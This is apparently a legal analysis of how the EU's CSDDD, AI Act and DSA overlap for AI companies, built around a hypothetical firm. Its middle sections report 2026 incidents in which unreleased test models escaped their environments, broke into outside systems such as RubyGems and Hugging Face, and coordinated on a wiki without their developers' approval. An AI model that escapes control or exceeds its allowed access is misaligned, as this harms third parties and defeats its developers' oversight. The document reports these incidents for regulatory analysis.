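The changes to the AI Act and the DSA come closest to real coordination. Under a recital in the AI Omnibus, officials who examine an AI system in one of the largest platforms or search engines should start from the company's DSA risk assessment and audit. This could spare Pellworth some repeated explanations, but the AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act. The recital also covers only AI systems, so Pellworth's model still needs a separate assessment.

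According to the same recital, authorities may use information obtained under one of the two laws to enforce the other only if the company agrees. Pellworth could consent and avoid some paperwork, or refuse and make the officials ask again. The rule protects companies' rights of defence, but it is odd in a reform meant to reduce duplicate requests.

Omnibus I did not coordinate the CSDDD with the AI Act or the Digital Services Act, though its supporters can fairly reply that companies outside the CSDDD have one fewer law to follow. Most of the companies that left the CSDDD's scope probably never trained a frontier model or ran a very large platform, so they had no overlap between the three laws to remove. The companies most likely to face all three are the very large ones that remain in scope.

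It would be better to reduce the overlap by extending Graux and colleagues' idea to the CSDDD, so that Pellworth could reuse its DSA analysis of users' privacy where the two laws cover the same question. Pellworth would still need to assess the labellers' conditions in Nairobi separately, because neither the DSA nor the AI Act's systemic-risk rules require it to. Exempting Pellworth from the CSDDD would also save it the cost of that assessment, even though the assessment doesn't duplicate anything.

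## Which law prevails when the duties overlap

From July 2029, Pellworth will have to check the same chatbot for harm under the CSDDD, the AI Act and the DSA. The CSDDD has a clause on which law takes priority in a conflict. The AI Act has several clauses on other EU laws, and its Recital 118 links some of its duties to the DSA. These provisions excuse Pellworth from very little, and usually no law prevails over the others because the company can obey all three.

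### Article 1(3) of the CSDDD

The first sentence of Article 1(3) leaves intact whatever other EU laws require on human, employment and social rights, the environment and climate change. The second sentence covers conflicts. In the consolidated text published by the European Union, it lets another EU law override the CSDDD, subject to three conditions and a limit:

- A provision of the CSDDD must conflict with a provision of the other law.
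- The other law must pursue the same objectives.
- Its obligations must be "more extensive or more specific".
- It then prevails only "to the extent of the conflict".

A future EU law could require AI companies to use one approved laboratory for tests on biological weapons. If Pellworth found that the laboratory's technicians handled viruses without protective equipment, and failed to persuade the laboratory to change this, the CSDDD could require Pellworth, as a last resort, to suspend the contract. The testing law would require it to continue. If the testing law met the other conditions, Pellworth would keep using the laboratory. It would still have to press for better protection, because that duty doesn't conflict with the testing law.

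It is unclear whether the AI Act has the same objectives as the CSDDD. The AI Act aims to improve the internal market and encourage the use of AI, while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. The CSDDD aims to protect human rights and the environment. A court could find that the two laws share the objective of protecting fundamental rights, or decide that their purposes differ because one regulates AI products and the other regulates corporate conduct.

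The clause fits some other laws much better. The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Together with the CS3D, other special regulations establish due diligence obligations*, describes the CSDDD as the general law, alongside special due diligence laws for particular sectors, raw materials, rights or products. The EU's conflict minerals regulation, for example, requires importers of tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold to check their suppliers. Those checks are a form of human rights due diligence, so the regulation shares the CSDDD's objectives.

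On the third test, the AI Act is more specific about how to test a model, while the CSDDD has more extensive duties towards suppliers' workers. Article 1(3) requires comparing obligations one at a time, so Pellworth could not use the AI Act's detailed testing rules to escape its duties in Nairobi.

The clause is also older than the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, so the Commission can't have written it with those rules in mind. The Commission's 2022 proposal for the CSDDD, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)71*, already contained the clause in nearly the same words before lawmakers added the model rules to the AI Act.

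### When overlap becomes conflict

Two laws that cover the same activity overlap, but they conflict only when a company cannot obey one without breaking the other. The DSA requires Pellworth to assess its chatbot every year, while the CSDDD requires it to check its due diligence at least every five years, and sooner if something significant changes. If Pellworth checks every year, it meets both timetables.

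The same is true when one law permits something that another forbids. Under the CSDDD, a company that can't deal with every harm at once may start with the most severe and likely ones. Pellworth might therefore postpone fixing a modest security flaw in its model. If the AI Act requires it to fix the flaw now, it can do so without breaking the CSDDD, which allows the delay but doesn't require it.

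In 2018, the EU's Court of Justice interpreted a similar clause narrowly in *Wind Tre*, a case about Italian phone companies that had sold SIM cards with paid services already switched on. The clause, in EU consumer law, lets more specific EU rules prevail if there is a conflict. The court held that a conflict exists only if the more specific rules impose duties that make it impossible for a company to comply with both laws.

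The court could read Article 1(3) of the CSDDD more loosely, but the wording is so similar that this seems unlikely. On the strict reading, real conflicts between the CSDDD and the AI Act or the DSA are hard to find, because the laws mostly require companies to assess and reduce harm, and a company can nearly always do more of both.

### What Omnibus I added

Omnibus I rewrote the first two paragraphs of Article 1 but left the priority clause unchanged. It also added a fourth paragraph, under which the CSDDD's due diligence rules do not affect other laws on human rights, employment or the environment, except for "general due diligence obligations".

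The European Union explains this change in Recital 36 of Omnibus I by saying that due diligence is meant to complement specific legal obligations, not replace them. The examples it places outside the CSDDD's scope include rules on working time, workplace safety, building standards and product safety. The AI Act is close enough to product-safety law that the same reasoning should cover it. Its duties for AI models are probably not "general due diligence obligations" either, because they concern particular models rather than the company's conduct as a whole.

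The recital excludes the obligations in other laws from the CSDDD's scope, but not the harm those laws address. The exclusion of product safety therefore does not mean that any harm from Pellworth's products is outside the directive, though the company might argue that it does. The recital also lists building standards and workplace safety. If a specific safety law were enough to remove a harm from the directive, a fire at a supplier's factory would no longer count. Lawmakers can hardly have intended that, since unsafe factories were among the main reasons for having the CSDDD.

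### Two readings of the AI Act and the CSDDD

*The EU AI Act and the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive*, published by the British Institute of International and Comparative Law (BIICL), a research institute in London, covers how the two laws fit together. Its example is an AI system for hiring or managing staff, which the AI Act classifies as high-risk. The issue is whether complying with the AI Act is enough if the company's system harms workers' rights.

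A specific law (*lex specialis*) traditionally takes priority over a general one. BIICL expects companies to argue that the AI Act is the specific law, so following its rules on risk management and transparency also satisfies the CSDDD.

This argument is incomplete because BIICL's summary of Article 1(3) leaves out a condition. The more specific law overrides the other only if the two provisions conflict. A company can follow the AI Act's rules for a hiring tool and also consult the workers the tool affects, so those two duties don't conflict.

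No provision treats compliance with the AI Act as compliance with the CSDDD, though lawmakers have written rules like this elsewhere. The adopted text of the AI Omnibus, published by the Council of the European Union (2026), refers to one in the Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products. If a high-risk AI system meets that law's essential security requirements and the maker's declaration of conformity covers them, the system is "deemed to comply" with the AI Act's security requirements too.

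The AI Act's grace period for existing high-risk systems causes another problem for this reading. In July 2029, the maker of a hiring tool launched before December 2027 might have little AI Act compliance to show. It would be strange if the CSDDD required less of that company because the AI Act is more specific, even though the AI Act did not yet apply to the tool.

Pellworth can still use the results of its AI Act testing in its CSDDD assessment. Article 8 of the CSDDD lets companies use independent reports, digital tools and other suitable sources when they look for harm. It also requires only "appropriate measures", which depend partly on how severe and likely the harm is. If Pellworth has tested its model thoroughly under the AI Act, the German supervisor may well decide that the model needs no more testing. The CSDDD duty would still apply, but Pellworth would have met it through the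 testing it had already done.

### Consulting workers

On the other reading, the CSDDD adds duties that the AI Act lacks. BIICL's main example is consultation. AI may affect millions of jobs in the EU, so BIICL thinks large providers of high-risk systems should consult workers and their representatives as part of due diligence. The AI Act does not require this, and BIICL concludes that the CSDDD should arguably prevail here.

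The text of the two laws mostly supports applying both duties. Article 26 of the AI Act requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. The CSDDD goes further by requiring companies to consult stakeholders, who include the company's employees, those of its subsidiaries and business partners, and their trade unions. Both duties can apply without the CSDDD prevailing over the AI Act, because consulting workers breaks no rule in the AI Act.

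The duty to consult stakeholders is narrower than BIICL suggests, partly because BIICL wrote before lawmakers agreed the final text of Omnibus I. Companies now have to consult stakeholders at only three stages: when they identify harm, when they draw up action plans and when they design a remedy. According to a recital in Omnibus I, they need to consult only people with a link to the stage in question. People outside the company and its business partners count as stakeholders only if its activities could directly affect their rights or interests.

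Losing a job to AI is also not automatically an adverse impact, because an adverse impact requires a breach of a protected right. There is therefore a strong case that an employer in the CSDDD's scope should consult its own staff when it uses a hiring tool on them, and that Pellworth should consult the labellers in Nairobi. The case is much weaker for Pellworth consulting every office worker in Europe whose job might one day change.

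Filodiritto's *Compliance through Assessing Fundamental Rights* warns that, without coordination, companies using high-risk AI could face two impact assessments. The AI Act requires some of them to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use a system, and the CSDDD requires a human rights assessment of their operations. This is a fair criticism of how the laws are designed, but it rests on the assumption that both duties apply.

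BIICL wants the Commission to explain how the laws fit together. The Commission could sensibly do this in the general guidelines on due diligence that it must publish by 26 July 2027. Courts would not have to follow the guidelines, but companies would have the Commission's explanation two years before their duties begin.

### The AI Act's clauses on other EU law

Recital 9 of the AI Act describes the Act as complementary to existing EU law on fundamental rights, employment, the protection of workers and product safety, among other subjects. It is safe to treat the CSDDD as existing law because it entered into force a week before the AI Act, even though the EU adopted both on the same day, 13 June 2024. The shared adoption date also means that the traditional rule that a later law overrides an earlier one does little to settle which of the two prevails.

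Some of the same ideas appear in the AI Act's Article 2, which is binding. It preserves EU rules on personal data, consumer protection and product safety, as well as the DSA's rules on when online services are liable for their users' content. It also lets the EU and its member states keep or adopt rules on employers' use of AI that are more favourable to workers. It does not mention the CSDDD.

Each law therefore leaves the other's duties in place. If those duties conflicted, each law might appear to yield to the other. Article 1(3) would resolve this, because it is the only one of these clauses that specifies which law prevails.

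### National laws that transpose the CSDDD

Regulations and directives have equal rank in EU law, so the AI Act doesn't outrank the CSDDD just because it is a regulation. National law ranks below both. Pellworth will follow the CSDDD through a German law. If a rule in that law conflicted with the AI Act, a German court would have to set the rule aside, even though Germany had passed it to carry out an EU directive.

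This matters most where Germany goes further than the CSDDD requires, as Article 4 allows. Germany could probably set standards for data labelling, which the AI Act hardly covers. It probably could not require every frontier model to pass a German safety test before release, because the AI Act sets common conditions for placing models on the EU market and only the Commission enforces them. A German rule on consulting staff about hiring software would be easier to defend, because Article 2 of the AI Act expressly allows rules that favour workers.

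Until July 2029, any conflict between the AI Act and the existing French or German due diligence law is between EU and national law, so the AI Act prevails.

### Recital 118 and the DSA

Recital 118 of the AI Act is more lenient towards companies whose AI models and systems are part of a very large platform or search engine. The DSA already requires these companies to assess and reduce systemic risks, so the recital presumes that they have also met the "corresponding obligations" of the AI Act. The presumption does not apply if "significant systemic risks" that the DSA does not cover "emerge and are identified in such models" (quoted from DATUREX's *Recital 118*).

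The word "corresponding" limits the presumption, because many of the AI Act's duties have no close match in the DSA. The table shows how far the presumption could apply to Pellworth's model, which is part of its chatbot.

| AI Act duty | Closest DSA duty | Could the presumption cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Assess and mitigate systemic risks (Art. 55) | Yearly assessment and mitigation (Arts. 34, 35) | Yes, for risks that arise through the chatbot |
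| Evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (Art. 55) | Testing and adapting algorithms (Art. 35) | Partly, at most |
| Report serious incidents (Art. 55) | No close match | No |
| Protect the model against theft and attack (Art. 55) | No close match | No |
| Keep technical documentation and publish a summary of training content (Art. 53) | No close match | No |

The exception narrows the presumption further. *AI Act and DSA* (2025) summarises a paper by the legal researcher Theodoros Karathanasis, who starts from the different meanings of systemic risk in the two laws. Karathanasis thinks that because the DSA focuses on how a service works and how people use it, it does not fully address a model whose goals differ from its developer's, or one that helps people cause serious harm. If such a risk emerges, the presumption no longer holds and the AI Act's duties apply directly.

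The DSA also covers public security and people's misuse of a service, so the line is less clear than this suggests. If someone uses Pellworth's chatbot to plan an attack with a biological weapon, both laws could apply. But Pellworth also sells businesses access to the same model, and an attacker could reach it through one of them without using the chatbot. Even an excellent DSA assessment could leave out this route entirely.

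The exception is also somewhat circular. It applies once someone has identified a risk that the DSA does not cover, but the usual way to identify one is to test the model, which the presumption might excuse the company from doing. A company that stopped testing would be less likely to find a risk that would restore its duty to test. The AI Office could find the risk in its own evaluation, as could outside researchers, but neither has the developer's access to the model from the start of training.

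Karathanasis expects unclear rules like this one to make companies assess too much, carrying out exhaustive and costly reviews to prove that they comply. Pellworth would probably do the same, because a second set of tests costs far less than a dispute with the Commission over whether it had to run them.

### The legal force of a recital

EU laws begin with recitals, which explain why lawmakers adopted the rules, followed by the binding articles. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the 2026 amendments, explains that recitals are not binding by themselves, though authorities and courts use them to interpret the articles. The Court of Justice has repeatedly held that a recital cannot justify departing from an article.

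Recital 118 has no matching article. Article 55 applies to every provider of a model with systemic risk, with no exception for models inside a platform or search engine. It lets providers rely on codes of practice and official technical standards to show compliance, so lawmakers could have added DSA assessments to that list.

A court could still use the recital to interpret Article 55. It might, for example, treat a good DSA assessment as strong evidence that Pellworth has dealt with the risks its chatbot poses to elections. It is much less likely to hold that the recital cancels a duty in the article.

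The AI Omnibus uses more cautious language for AI systems. Under its Recital 32, officials start from the company's DSA assessment and audit, but the recital contains no presumption that the company has complied with the AI Act. It also lets the Commission's DSA staff seek the AI Office's opinion on an "earlier or parallel" risk assessment under the AI Act. This wording would make little sense if a DSA assessment always replaced the AI Act assessment.

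### ChatGPT as a search engine

ChatGPT was the first AI chatbot to come under the DSA's strictest rules (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). The DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the Commission reasoned that ChatGPT meets this definition because it can search the web in response to a user's prompt. The firm expects companies with similar assistants to read the decision closely.

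Before the designation, a Commission source gave a similar explanation in Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*. The source said that ChatGPT is like a search engine because it can direct people to a website, but that the conclusion would have been different if ChatGPT had been part of a social network, as Grok is. Similar models can therefore fall into different DSA categories depending on how companies package them.

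Researchers at The Future Society, an AI governance think tank, go further in *Between Search and Platform* (2026) and describe ChatGPT as a mixture of a search engine and an online platform. They cite features such as custom versions of the chatbot that users can build and share. These features did not lead the Commission to designate ChatGPT as a platform as well as a search engine, but they could become important if sharing them grows popular.

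Search Engine Journal counted four months from the announcement on 31 August, which gives a deadline of 31 December 2026. The European Commission counts from notification of the decision, and its notice gives the deadline as "by January 2027". January 2027 is the date to use, and as of early December 2026 the stricter duties have not begun.

From then on, OpenAI will have to give approved researchers access to data, in addition to the yearly assessment and audit. Vermeulen and Lemoine add that, because OpenAI recently began opening ChatGPT to advertisers across Europe, it must also publish an archive of advertisements and include its advertising system in the risk assessment.

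### Whether the designation covers ordinary chat

The Commission designated ChatGPT as a whole, according to Search Engine Journal, although the user figure behind the decision counts only people who use its search function. Vermeulen and Lemoine also find no sign that the decision separates one function from another. The strict duties could therefore be read as covering only search or every conversation.

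The best precedent for the narrow reading is Snapchat, whose messaging service stayed outside the designation. The DSA generally does not treat private messages between people as publication, which is a good reason to leave messaging out of the rules for large platforms. That reason does not apply to ChatGPT, because a conversation with it involves only one person, though ordinary chat may still be excluded for another reason.

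The narrow reading is also awkward in practice because the chatbot often decides whether to search. If two people ask how much paracetamol is safe for a child, the model might check a health authority's website for one but answer the other from memory and get the dose wrong. If the strict duties covered only the first answer, OpenAI could shrink its regulated service by making the model search less. Article 34 covers the design of the service and its algorithms, and when to search is one of the most important design choices for a search engine. At the very least, the mechanism that makes this choice should count as part of the search engine.

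This does not make every conversation part of a search engine. If a user turns off web search and asks for a poem, the DSA's strictest rules would cover the poem only on a fairly broad reading of "related systems". The Commission will probably have to take a position on this when it reviews OpenAI's first assessment.

### Whether Recital 118 could cover OpenAI's models

The models behind ChatGPT are clearly part of the designated service, so OpenAI could try to rely on the presumption in Recital 118. That recital concerns AI "embedded" in a platform or search engine, and the AI Omnibus distinguishes AI systems embedded in such a service from those that qualify as one. ChatGPT is itself the search engine, so "embedded" is an odd description of it, but the word fits the models inside it on any ordinary meaning.

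OpenAI cannot yet rely on a presumption of compliance because it is not yet subject to the DSA's strict duties. The AI Office can already enforce the AI Act's duties for AI models.

After January, the presumption would apply only "to the extent that" the models are part of ChatGPT. OpenAI also sells access to its models to other businesses, which use them in products the Commission has not designated. Article 55 covers the models wherever customers use them. At most, OpenAI could use its DSA work to show that it has dealt with risks such as false election information in ChatGPT's answers.

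Recital 118's presumption of compliance probably would not cover the risks that matter most. If a model inside ChatGPT could escape and hack another company, as two of OpenAI's test models did in July 2026, the danger would not come from its use as a search engine, and OpenAI would already have good reason to know about it. It would be rash for OpenAI to rely on the recital to skip the AI Act's risk assessment. If the AI Office disagreed, the company would have to use a non-binding recital to justify not following a binding article.

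## Whether the duties reach models that have not been released

In 2026, AI models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were testing gained access to outside organisations' computer systems. OpenAI's models got into RubyGems, a site where programmers share software, in May and into Hugging Face in July. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had entered three organisations' systems. According to Soares, Google disclosed in September that a Gemini model had done the same at three companies.

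The AI Act and the CSDDD differ most over models that have not been released. The AI Act's duties for models depend on a model being placed on the market, while the CSDDD applies to a company's conduct and has no such condition. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises reporting by the broadcaster Euronews, OpenAI and Anthropic had not yet placed the models involved on the EU market when these incidents happened.

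Suppose Pellworth is training a successor to its frontier model and has not decided whether to sell it. It is unclear how much of the AI Act applies to the successor today.

### Why testing may fall outside the AI Act

Article 2 applies the model rules to companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) examines the definitions in detail. Placing a model on the market involves supplying it for distribution or use "in the course of a commercial activity". If Pellworth tests the successor on its own servers, it is not obvious that it has supplied the model to anyone.

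Article 2(8) also expressly excludes research, testing and development of AI systems and models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service". The definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before that point.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, relies on the exclusion, telling Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity" and that its drafters never imagined agents escaping during tests. Scannell thinks it would be "a bit of a stretch" to say that an agent's escape means its developer put it into service.

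The exclusion sensibly lets a university or start-up experiment without first preparing a legal file. But *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) traces the resulting gaps to three assumptions in product law: that development and deployment happen at different times, that risk comes from use outside the company, and that duties begin when a product enters the market. These assumptions suit a product like a toy, which can't hurt a child before it leaves the designer's workshop, but they fit a model poorly if it can reach other people's computers before anyone has decided to sell it.

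### Tests that affect real systems

The exclusion in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions. If Pellworth tested the successor by having it answer real customers' complaints for a month, Pellworth could not rely on the exclusion. MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, notes that it is unclear how this limit applies when a model escapes from a test environment that its developer meant to be closed.

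The AI Act defines testing in real-world conditions as the temporary testing of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation. This definition fits a planned trial much better than an accident. Nobody at Pellworth would have intended the successor to break into another company, so a court that followed the definition closely would probably not treat an escape as a real-world test.

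A court that looked at the purpose of the limit might disagree, because lawmakers wanted the Act to apply once a test could affect outsiders. Risto Uuk, who leads European policy at the Future of Life Institute, which works on AI risk, told MLex that the Act can't create a "regulatory black hole" for an experimental agent operating in the real world.

Even if Uuk is right about the exclusion in Article 2(8), the Commission could not apply the model rules to Pellworth on that ground alone. Article 2(1) still requires a model on the EU market, and a trial or an escape would have to meet that condition too.

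### Duties before release

The Commission has good evidence that some duties start before a model is released. Under Recital 114, the provider of a model with systemic risk should evaluate it "in particular prior to its first placing on the market" and take measures throughout its life. Article 55, which is binding, covers systemic risks that stem from a model's development as well as its use. Article 52, also binding, can require Pellworth to notify the Commission before training ends, because the company may already know that the model will meet the compute threshold.

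The Code of Practice is more explicit about unreleased models. According to Pistillo, its signatories agree to assess systemic risk throughout a model's life, and to continue developing or using the model only if they judge the risk acceptable. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed. The Commission told Soares that the duties apply to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement".

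Scannell's reading cannot easily explain these provisions, because a duty to evaluate a model before release would mean little if the Act did not apply to anything that happened before release. The provisions do fit a narrower reading, on which a company that releases a model must be able to show that it managed the risks during development. But nothing in them clearly requires the same of a company that never releases the model, and the Act defines a provider of a model as someone who develops it *and* places it on the market. The Code doesn't settle this either, because it is a way of showing compliance with the Act and can't extend the Act to models the Act does not cover.

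The narrower reading would give Pellworth an odd incentive to abandon a model after an incident, and the incentive would be stronger the worse the incident was. Suppose the successor escapes in May. The Commission can ask what Pellworth did to prevent the escape if the company releases the model in the EU in October, but it may have no power to ask if the company abandons the model.

The Commission's guidelines on when a changed model counts as a new one may avoid this problem. If the successor were a further-trained version of the model Pellworth already sells, it would count as already released, and the exclusion for work before market placement would not apply. The exclusion would apply if Pellworth had started a fresh training run. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that OpenAI attributed the Hugging Face breach chiefly to an internal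 research model that it never released. The legal position could therefore depend on which training run produced that model.

### Models that a company uses but does not sell

AI companies often use a model internally for weeks or months before releasing it. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before its release. He also cites METR's May 2026 estimate that the best internal models were about two months ahead of the best public ones. Companies also use unreleased models to build the next ones. California's SB 53 expressly covers risks from internal use, but the AI Act does not mention internal use by name.

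Pistillo thinks the Act can nevertheless cover it, and the most persuasive version of the argument has three steps:

1. A model on its own is of little use to staff. The company builds it into a tool, such as a coding assistant, with access to files and computers. That tool is an AI system.
2. The Act applies to AI systems that a company puts into service, and the definition of putting into service includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union".
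3. Under Recital 97, when a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market.

A more direct argument is that using a model internally counts as placing it on the market. EU guidance on product rules describes commercial activity as supplying goods in a business-related context, and the EU's deforestation regulation includes goods that a trader uses in its own business. The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models list using a model for internal processes as an example of placing it on the market. Pistillo is less confident of this argument because it stretches the ordinary meaning of "placing on the market" and leaves little difference between that and "putting into service".

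Recital 97 also exempts a company's own model from the model duties if the company uses it only for internal work that its products and services for others do not depend on, and if this use does not affect people's rights. Pellworth could probably use this exception for a model that schedules its meeting rooms, but it could not use it for one that screens every answer its chatbot gives, because the chatbot depends on that screening.

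Article 2(6) separately exempts models that a company develops and puts into service for the sole purpose of scientific research and development. Pellworth might argue that automating its own AI research fits this exception. The word "sole" makes that argument difficult if Pellworth also plans to sell the model or already uses it to write advertising copy.

Geography is a bigger weakness in the argument. Pellworth has no branch in the EU, so if only its American staff use the successor, there may be no "own use in the Union". The Act also covers foreign systems whose output someone uses in the EU. Pistillo's example is a developer that runs a research system abroad and shares its results with European staff, but Pellworth has no European staff. One could argue that code written by the successor is output used in the EU once it runs in the chatbot there, but that is much harder to defend.

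No court has ruled on these questions. The table gives the answer that seems more likely for each thing Pellworth might do with the successor, assuming the successor comes from a fresh training run.

| What Pellworth does with the successor | Do the AI Act's model duties apply? |
|---|---|
| Tests it, then sells it in the EU | Yes, including to risks during development |
| Tests it, then abandons it | Probably not |
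| Opens a Dublin office and gives staff there a coding tool built on it | Probably, unless an exception applies |
| Gives the same tool only to staff in the US | Doubtful |
| Loses control of it in a test, and it damages a company in the EU | Disputed; the Commission thinks they can |

Pistillo concludes that internal use can bring a model under the Act, but that research and testing before internal use arguably remain outside it. This helps the Commission much more with a model that staff already rely on for daily work than with one that is still only being tested.

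### The Commission's position on escaped models

The Commission told MLex in September that internal use of a model, including the testing at OpenAI and Anthropic, might count as placing it on the market, and that it would judge each incident separately. In October an unnamed official gave Euronews a different explanation, saying, "We won't enforce in the testing phase." The official added that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face, which has customers in the EU. According to Bot Mutiny, the Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

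The comparison is a good reason to have a law about escapes, but it does not show that the AI Act covers them. Under the Act, whether a model has been placed on the market depends on whether someone supplied it, not on whether it had an effect. Gianmarco Gori points out that under the EU's directive on product liability, a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against the manufacturer's will. Gori told Soares that for AI, what the provider did to prevent the escape may matter more. That would be a better test, but the AI Act does not contain it.

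Gori sees no consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to models still in testing. Brando Benifei is more confident about the powers, but he told Soares that they cover dangerous models "placed on the EU market", which does not settle whether they also cover models in testing. He favours clearer rules to discourage companies from acting irresponsibly, but does not want to ban research.

Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green who also helped negotiate the Act, said the case-by-case approach doesn't provide enough legal certainty. He wants the Commission to explain its reading of the exclusion as soon as possible. He told MLex that if the exclusion does cover a model that breaks out of a test, lawmakers will have to update the Act. This seems right, because a company designing a test needs to know in advance whether the Act applies, and it can't rely on an official's remarks to journalists for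 that.

Scannell also questions what the AI Office could do even if the duties did reach unreleased models. Scannell told MLex that the Office cannot restrict models from the EU market and that its strongest power is to impose fines. The claim about restriction seems to conflict with Article 93, which lets the Commission request such restrictions. But restriction and recall are of little use against a model that was never on the market. It would be more useful to request better safeguards during tests and fine the company if it refused.

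### Which incidents a company must report

Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). The Code of Practice adds deadlines, which The Next Web reports as five days for cybersecurity breaches and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

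OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office, which is weak evidence that the company accepts that the duty covers unreleased models. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, explains that the Commission has made clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. A cautious company might therefore report an incident even if it thought the Act did not apply.

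OpenAI filed no formal report on RubyGems, a Commission spokesperson told Euractiv (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, 18 September). RubyGems had suspended new registrations for four days in May and removed more than 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026). OpenAI said its agents had used the site for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm claims that they had tried to exploit security flaws.

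Soares says the Act required the missing report, but Euractiv notes that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require one. A four-day suspension is not obviously "irreversible", and much would depend on whether the agents caused serious harm to property. OpenAI may have a second defence under Article 2(8) if the agents ran on models it had not released.

Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported another incident, in which its agents took over a disused German-language wiki for two months and left about 18,000 posts there. Euractiv wrote that it had not. The Next Web, citing Reuters, wrote that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier had confirmed receiving a report but would not say when it arrived. Regnier's confirmation is the stronger evidence, and Euractiv may have relied on information from before OpenAI sent the report. It remains unknown whether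 OpenAI reported the incident without undue delay.

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident but that future incidents may fall outside the duty. The wiki shows how this could happen. Nobody has demonstrated measurable harm from it, but a regulator would want to know about agents that coordinate for two months without their developer's approval.

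A reporting duty also works only if the company notices the incident. Outside researchers, not OpenAI, revealed both the wiki and RubyGems cases. According to Bot Mutiny, members of the AI Act's scientific panel have warned the Commission that many incidents may go unreported.

### Enforcement since August 2026

On 31 July, the Commission was already talking to OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents, Foo reported for Reuters in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Its power to enforce the AI Act's rules on models began two days later. The Commission's notice about the new powers, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, lists loss of control and cyber offence among the systemic risks that providers must address.

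The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported the requests two days later, which fits that date. Some accounts give 1 September, when the Commission discussed the requests publicly, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

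The requests went to more than 30 companies, so they were not yet an inquiry into particular escapes. Regnier said the questions were mostly about safety and copyright. Providers of models with systemic risk also had to answer questions about Article 55. Uuk thought the requests were a necessary first step but not enough on their own to enforce the Act.

On 9 October, Henna Virkkunen told the scientific panel that the Commission's requests covered security, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). On 14 October, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the hacks. Both companies had provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office had judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

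It is unclear whether these were new requests or part of the August round. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, dates them to October and adds that the Commission wanted to know whether the breaches had affected organisations based in the EU. That question is much narrower than the ones Regnier described, which suggests a second round.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies, which could open in December or be delayed until January. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. As of 6 December, the Commission had not opened a case, and neither the requests nor the preparations are a finding that either company broke the law.

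Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. That argument is stronger than the theory that a model's escape counts as placing it on the market, because Article 55 expressly mentions risks from development. The Commission would still have to connect the duty to a model the company had placed on the market.

OpenAI and Anthropic could also argue that the Commission may not punish them for either incident, because both happened before 2 August, when it gained the power to impose fines under the model rules. The duties themselves had already applied for a year by then. A case about tests that remained poorly secured after that date would avoid this argument.

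### Unreleased models under the DSA and the CSDDD

The DSA covers a little of what happens before a launch. If adding the successor to the chatbot were a big enough change to require a new risk assessment, Pellworth would have to examine the model before using it to answer searches. These rules don't cover a model that never becomes part of the chatbot.

The CSDDD's due diligence duty applies whether Pellworth sells the successor, uses it internally or abandons it. Training and testing are part of the company's own operations, where it must look for potential as well as actual harm. The duty also covers operations outside the EU, including testing in the United States.

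If the successor escaped during a test in 2030 and disabled a Lyon hospital's patient records, the Commission might spend years in court arguing over whether the model had been placed on the market under the AI Act. The German supervisor could skip that question and examine whether Pellworth had looked for such a danger and taken appropriate measures against it.

But the harm must involve a right or prohibition listed in the directive's annex. A threat to patients' lives would probably qualify, but corrupted files at a software company might not, even if Pellworth had been just as careless. From what is publicly known, the incidents at RubyGems and Hugging Face look more like the software company's case. The CSDDD might therefore not have covered them even if its duties, which begin in July 2029, had already applied.

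## Which harms and whose rights each law covers

The CSDDD defines harm by the rights and prohibitions listed in its annex. The DSA and the AI Act have their own lists, and both use the term "systemic risk" for the harm they cover. A serious harm can therefore fall under one of these laws but not the other two.

### The rights in the CSDDD's annex

Part I of the annex has two sections. One lists specific rights and prohibitions, and the other lists the treaties they come from, including the UN's two main human rights covenants and several conventions of the International Labour Organization (ILO). Some of the listed items matter a good deal to an AI company:

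- the right to life;
- the ban on arbitrary or unlawful interference with a person's privacy;
- the right to fair wages and safe working conditions;
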